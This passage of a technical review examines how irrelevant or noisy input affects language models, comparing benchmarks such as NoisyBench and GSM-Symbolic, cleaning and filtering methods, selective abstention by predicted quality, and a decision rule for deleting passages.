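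A deployed version would have to use the model's own first attempt in place of the right answer. If a distractor had caused that attempt, the gradients might well mark the distractor as important. The full score also needs so much memory that eight 92-gigabyte processors could handle only 12,000 tokens. For training, the researchers therefore switched to an approximation that needs less memory, the gradient of the embeddings.

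The training method finds low-gradient tokens in each example, adjusts their embeddings in the same way, and then updates the model's weights. It raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench-E, a set of twelve long-input tasks, from 48.61 to 50.92, compared with 48.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from code completion, which rose by 8.4 points, while the other four categories rose by an average of 0.8. Because the model was retrained, these results are only weak evidence of what gradients could do for a frozen one.

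### The remedies that failed on NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues found much less benefit from methods that don't change the model's weights. Their prompt followed a format designed to help models find and use information in a large collection of documents. The table shows the average score before and after adding the prompt.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
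| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 34.8 | 34.8 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 12.0 | 23.0 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 → 45.6 | 49.4 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 42.2 |

The apparent exception, the jump from 6.3 to 14.4, is mostly a product of the harmonic mean. The model's score on the retail customer-service test rose from 0.8 to 3.5, and without that test the average would have gone from 20.3 to 20.9. The drop with random chats is more robust, since without the retail test that average still falls from 31.7 to 26.9.

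The team also tried three methods of context engineering, the practice of managing the text a model receives. GEPA revises the prompt over several rounds, Dynamic Cheatsheet builds up notes from problem to problem, and Agentic Context Engineering maintains a "playbook" of up to 80,000 tokens. Gemini-3, a much stronger model than the ones being helped, revised the prompts and wrote the notes. None of the three methods noticeably improved performance.

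Lee and colleagues give two reasons. These methods often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. They also rely on language models, which the same noise can mislead.

Reinforcement learning worked better, especially with a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked section before answering. This resembles System 2 Attention, except that the model learns to do the extraction and the noise stays in its context. With random documents, the paper reports that this training raised Qwen3-4B's average from 35.7 to 55.5, although the eleven scores it lists have a harmonic mean of 44.6. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained only 1.1 to 2.8 points.

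### Whether the results conflict

NoisyBench and System 2 Attention tested different operations, so NoisyBench's negative results contradict System 2 Attention less directly than they seem to. The NoisyBench prompt leaves the noise in the input while the model answers. The instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences does the same, and it also failed to help consistently in Weston and Sukhbaatar's arithmetic test. GEPA, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering mainly refine general guidance for use across many problems. None of them is designed to write a clean copy of a particular noisy input and hide the original, as System 2 Attention does.

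The noise also differs. System 2 Attention had to remove an opinion or a single sentence from a short question, while NoisyBench adds long passages, the hardest of which resemble the question. A model can recognize "I think the answer is" without knowing the answer, but it may have to work out most of the answer before it can tell that a document is useless for a question that requires combining several documents.

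Further measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that models fail at this recognition. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used for reasoning and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to come from mistaking distractors for useful text. Qwen3-4B also gave the distractor much more attention in arithmetic problems it got wrong than in those it got right. If the same model cleans the input, it could easily make the same mistake and copy the distractor into the clean version.

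A simple model shows how good a cleaner has to be. Let C be the accuracy on clean inputs and N the accuracy on noisy ones. Suppose the cleaner removes the noise with probability r and, independently, deletes something essential with probability d, in which case the answer is wrong. Accuracy after cleaning is then

(1 − d) × [N + r(C − N)],

and cleaning helps only if

d < r(C − N) / [N + r(C − N)].

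For the trivia questions with opinions, C is 82.0 and N is 62.8. A cleaner that removes 90% of the opinions could delete something essential from as many as 22% of the questions and still break even. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on competition mathematics by only 4.5 points, so the same cleaner would have to damage fewer than 5% of those problems to break even. This may also explain Mistral's losses on Natural QA with easy noise, since nearly every mistake by the cleaner is a net loss when the noise does little harm.

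Hard distractors lower the same model's score by about two thirds on NoisyBench's retail test, so even an error-prone cleaning step should help there if it removes most of the noise. The remedies did not improve scores on tests like this one, which suggests that they left most of the noise in place and fits the view that they were not really filters.

The age of the models could matter too. LLaMA-2-70B-chat dates from 2023, whereas the NoisyBench models reason at length before they answer and may filter out some of the noise themselves. The results from *GSM-Noise* fit this explanation, since noise hurt closed models less and they had less to gain from cleaning.

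Running the two-step rewriting on NoisyBench could settle much of this. The experiment should record how often the rewritten input still contains the distractor and how often it has lost information needed for the task. It should also include a stronger model as the cleaner. Gemini-3 was strong enough, but it worked on prompts and notes, so its failure to help does not show how well it would rewrite the noisy input itself.

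## When unusual input should be kept, or the model should abstain

An out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar a text is, not whether the reader needs it. A filter that deletes high-scoring text can remove stray code and web addresses, which are usually useless, but it can also remove a sentence that is unfamiliar because it reports something that has never happened before.

### A report in which the unusual sentence is the news

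Suppose a water company uses a model to summarize weekly inspection reports on its dams. Its filter uses the score from the two-component example, RMD = 6z₁ − 9, where z₁ is the first component of a sentence's vector. In ordinary reports, z₁ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 99th percentile of z₁ is 2.33, so the threshold is 6 × 2.33 − 9, or about 5.

| Sentence in this week's report | z₁ | RMD | Filter |
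|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels were normal at all four sites. | 0.1 | −8.4 | Keeps |
| This is an automatic message, please do not reply. | −0.2 | −10.2 | Keeps |
| Police emptied the village after a farmer saw the east wall bulging. | 2.6 | 6.6 | Deletes |
| (web address of a hotel booking page) | 3.0 | 9.0 | Deletes |

The model never receives the sentence about the village, so it writes that water levels were normal. The filter also keeps the automatic message, which is useless but appears in every report. A threshold of 8 would work better here, but only because of the numbers in this example. A stranger event could easily score higher than the web address.

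The percentile rule does not protect against this mistake. The filter is designed to delete the most unusual clean sentences, so if 50 of 10,000 describe emergencies, it could delete all 50 and still meet its 1% target. Average summary quality would hardly change, so the company would have to test the filter separately on reports of unusual events. It could also protect sentences that contain certain words, as Sood and colleagues did for meeting transcripts, but a word list covers only the emergencies that someone anticipated.

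### When the whole document is unfamiliar

Filtering out unusual sentences does not help when a news summarizer receives a chat conversation. Nearly every line looks unlike news, so the filter would delete most of the conversation and keep only the few lines that happen to resemble an article. Those lines would not be a clean version of the input, because the conversation is not a news article with noise added. The operator can instead send the conversation to a model that handles conversations, summarize it anyway, or decline to summarize it.

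Ren and colleagues propose selective generation to decide when a model should summarize and when it should decline. The system predicts the quality of each output and withholds the lowest-scoring ones, for example by hiding the summary from the user.

The prediction combines the perplexity of the summary, which is a reasonable guide to quality on familiar documents but a poor one on unfamiliar ones, with the RMD of the document or its summary. Because the two scores have different ranges, Ren and colleagues convert each to a percentile rank and add the ranks:

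combined score = PR(perplexity) + PR(RMD), with PR(x) = 100 × R(x)/N.

Here R(x) is the rank of x among all N values, from lowest to highest. Suppose a summary has the 100th-lowest perplexity of 400 and the 380th-lowest RMD. Its combined score is 25 + 95 = 120, which is worse than the average of about 100, even though the model assigned the summary a relatively high probability. Ren and colleagues also tried a linear regression on the scores, fitted to 10% of the data.

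To test the predictions, they ran their BBC-trained summarizer on 100 documents from each of four datasets. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. The table shows how well each score predicted these ratings, measured by Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs of summaries the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

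| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| RMD of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |
| Separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |

A τ of 0.415 means that the summed ranks put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65% for perplexity. RMD barely predicts which BBC articles the model summarized well. It helps on the mixed set because it tells the datasets apart, and the model did worse on the unfamiliar ones. An operator whose documents all come from one familiar source would therefore gain nothing by adding RMD to perplexity. On conversations alone, perplexity was also nearly useless, with a τ of 0.068.

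Ren and colleagues then plotted the average rating of the remaining summaries against the share withheld. At almost every abstention rate, the combined scores gave the highest quality, and RMD alone beat perplexity alone. The summed ranks removed forum posts and conversations first, and left the BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles almost untouched until more than 30% of all summaries were withheld. Because the four datasets were of equal size, about 60% of the posts and conversations had been withheld by then.

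The gain in quality from withholding outputs depends on how many are bad. Suppose 80 of 100 summaries deserve a rating of 4 and the other 20 deserve a 2, so the average is 3.6. Withholding 20 at random leaves the average at 3.6, while withholding the 20 bad ones raises it to 4. If only half of the 20 withheld summaries are bad, the average rises to 3.75, and users lose ten good summaries.

Selective generation also worked for translation, with quality measured by BLEURT. RMD alone was worse than perplexity until the system withheld about 65% of the translations, and better after that. Combining the two scores worked best at almost all abstention rates, and kept the well-translated legal texts until the abstention rate was close to 100%.

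Abstaining this way has two practical drawbacks. The system has to write a summary before it can calculate that summary's perplexity, so abstaining can spare the reader a bad summary but saves little computation. Percentile ranks also depend on the other documents in the comparison, so a deployed system would need a fixed reference set, which its operator would have to update when the mix of documents changes.

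### Random text that seemed to help

Some experiments suggest that even useless text should stay in the input. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave small language models questions from Google searches, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and then added other passages. Placing one related passage without the answer before the correct one lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. Placing fourteen random passages there instead raised it from 56.4% to 58.6%, and four random passages raised MPT 7B's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%.

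The paper's headline gain of up to 35% comes from a more realistic test, in which the retrieved passages might not include the correct one. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly from four retrieved passages and 25.3% with fifteen random passages added. Adding Reddit posts or sentences made of random words helped too. When the correct passage was included, however, a single random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6%, and random passages did more harm when placed between the correct passage and the question.

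*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ACL 2025) extended this to seven kinds of noise and turned the questions into multiple choice. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets when the input contained the correct document plus one kind of noise.

| Added text | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Strings of random words | 89.9% | 88.1% |
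| Web addresses or code | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Off-topic documents | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Related documents without the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Spelling errors | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| False statements | 45.6% | 34.0% |

Krishna and colleagues built their filter to remove noise such as web addresses and code, but here these did no harm on average. Random words produced small gains for these two models. Across eight models, they raised accuracy on one dataset by an average of 7.5 points, but most of that came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained an average of 2.4 points. Llama 2's initial score was close to chance for four options, so it may have been failing at something other than the question, such as the answer format.

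Wu and colleagues suggest that noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence, but the small differences they found when comparing outputs by hand only weakly support this explanation. Out of 100 pairs of outputs per dataset, they preferred the reasoning with noise in 37 and without it in 31, on average. For format, the counts were 26 and 23.

A later replication, *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the gains that Cuconasu and colleagues had reported, but traced them to a problem with the model's outputs. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The experiment also cut off every output at 15 tokens. When given only the correct passage, Llama 3 produced placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, in 73.6% of its outputs,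 and 98.5% of those outputs were wrong. Adding random passages happened to make this failure less common.

The team then used each model's normal chat format, dropped the two instructions and allowed 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy with the correct passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

| Model | Original prompt, alone → with noise | Revised prompt, alone → with noise |
|---|---|---|
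| Llama 2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, noise helped none of the five models, and each did better without noise than it had ever done with noise under the original prompt. With a second revised prompt, noise helped only Qwen2.5, which rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat the multiple-choice tests, so the smaller gains on those tests remain unexplained. Before attributing a gain to random text, it makes sense to check the prompt and the length limit.

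In other tests, random documents ranged from harmless to harmful. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), extra documents lowered the correctness of Mistral's answers whether or not they resembled the question. In one case, correctness fell from 50.7 to 43.0. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with related ones of about the same length, using 270 questions about long reports and papers. GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% correctly from the right document alone, 76.7% with two random documents added (a difference of one question), and 74.8% with four. Accuracy was 73.7% with two related documents added and 70.7% with four.

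Across both sizes, the difference between related and random documents was statistically significant for GPT-5-mini, but results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were mixed. Better search may not remove the problem. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which Cuconasu and Filice co-wrote, reports that irrelevant passages are more likely to distract a model when the search system ranks them highly, so the passages most worth deleting also tend to look useful.

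### Irrelevant details in maths problems

Even people can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added relevant-sounding clauses to school maths problems that were meant to leave the answers unchanged. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

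Accuracy fell for every model in the study. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%. The largest drop was about 65%. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause did not restore their scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

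*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added clauses, so the rerun used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed.

On the unaudited problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-4o is the most informative case because the rerun used the version that was current when the original paper came out, so progress in models cannot explain why its drop disappeared. According to the post, models had reasonably guessed that the writer mentioned a detail because it mattered.

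Some of the rejected clauses support that argument. In one, officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and ruled them two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That plausibly changes his total, so a filter that deleted the clause could cause an error.

The audit probably also removed some fair distractors. It rejected a clause about last month's sale price but accepted one about unpaid leave in an earlier month. A second model, Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and their agreement was modest. Keeping only clauses that a language model recognizes as irrelevant may also favor clauses that other models can easily ignore. With 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a small real loss in accuracy could go unnoticed. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the kiwi error, because small kiwis still count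 toward the total.

The rerun therefore weakens the claim that one irrelevant clause causes a collapse, but without Apple's problems nobody can say how much of the original drop came from ambiguity. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) challenges a separate claim in the Apple study, that changing names and numbers lowers accuracy. It found a significant change in only 8 of 20 open models, and larger numbers in the new problems explained half of those cases. It did not test irrelevant clauses.

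### A rule for choosing what to do

An OOD score can flag passages worth checking, but deciding whether to delete one requires an estimate of the probability that it is useless. If losing a useful passage does c times as much harm as keeping a useless one, the filter should delete only when that probability is above c/(1 + c). Losing the sentence about the dam might do 100 times as much harm as keeping a useless one, so the filter would have to be about 99% sure. The checks below start with those that prevent the worst mistakes.

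1. Look at the whole document. If most of its sentences score as unfamiliar, delete nothing on the basis of that score. Send the document to a more suitable model if there is one, and otherwise go to step 5.

2. Repair damaged words if the context or another copy makes the original clear. Keep a record of the old text, especially for names and numbers. If several readings are plausible, treat the passage as in step 4.

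3. Delete a passage if there is separate evidence of what it is and the task does not need it. A page footer in a news article qualifies, and so does a block of code, unless the user asked about the code.

4. Keep any other unfamiliar passage and flag it. If a mistake would be costly, run the model with and without the passage. If the answers agree, the choice makes no difference to the result. If they differ, show the user the passage and both answers, or ask which reading is right.

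5. Abstain if the output is too likely to be bad. If a good output is worth g, a bad one costs b and abstaining costs nothing, the system should answer only when the probability of a good output is above b/(b + g). For a bad summary that does four times as much harm as a good one does good, that is 80%. A percentile rank is not a probability, so the operator has to check a sample of rated outputs to find the rank at which 80% are good.
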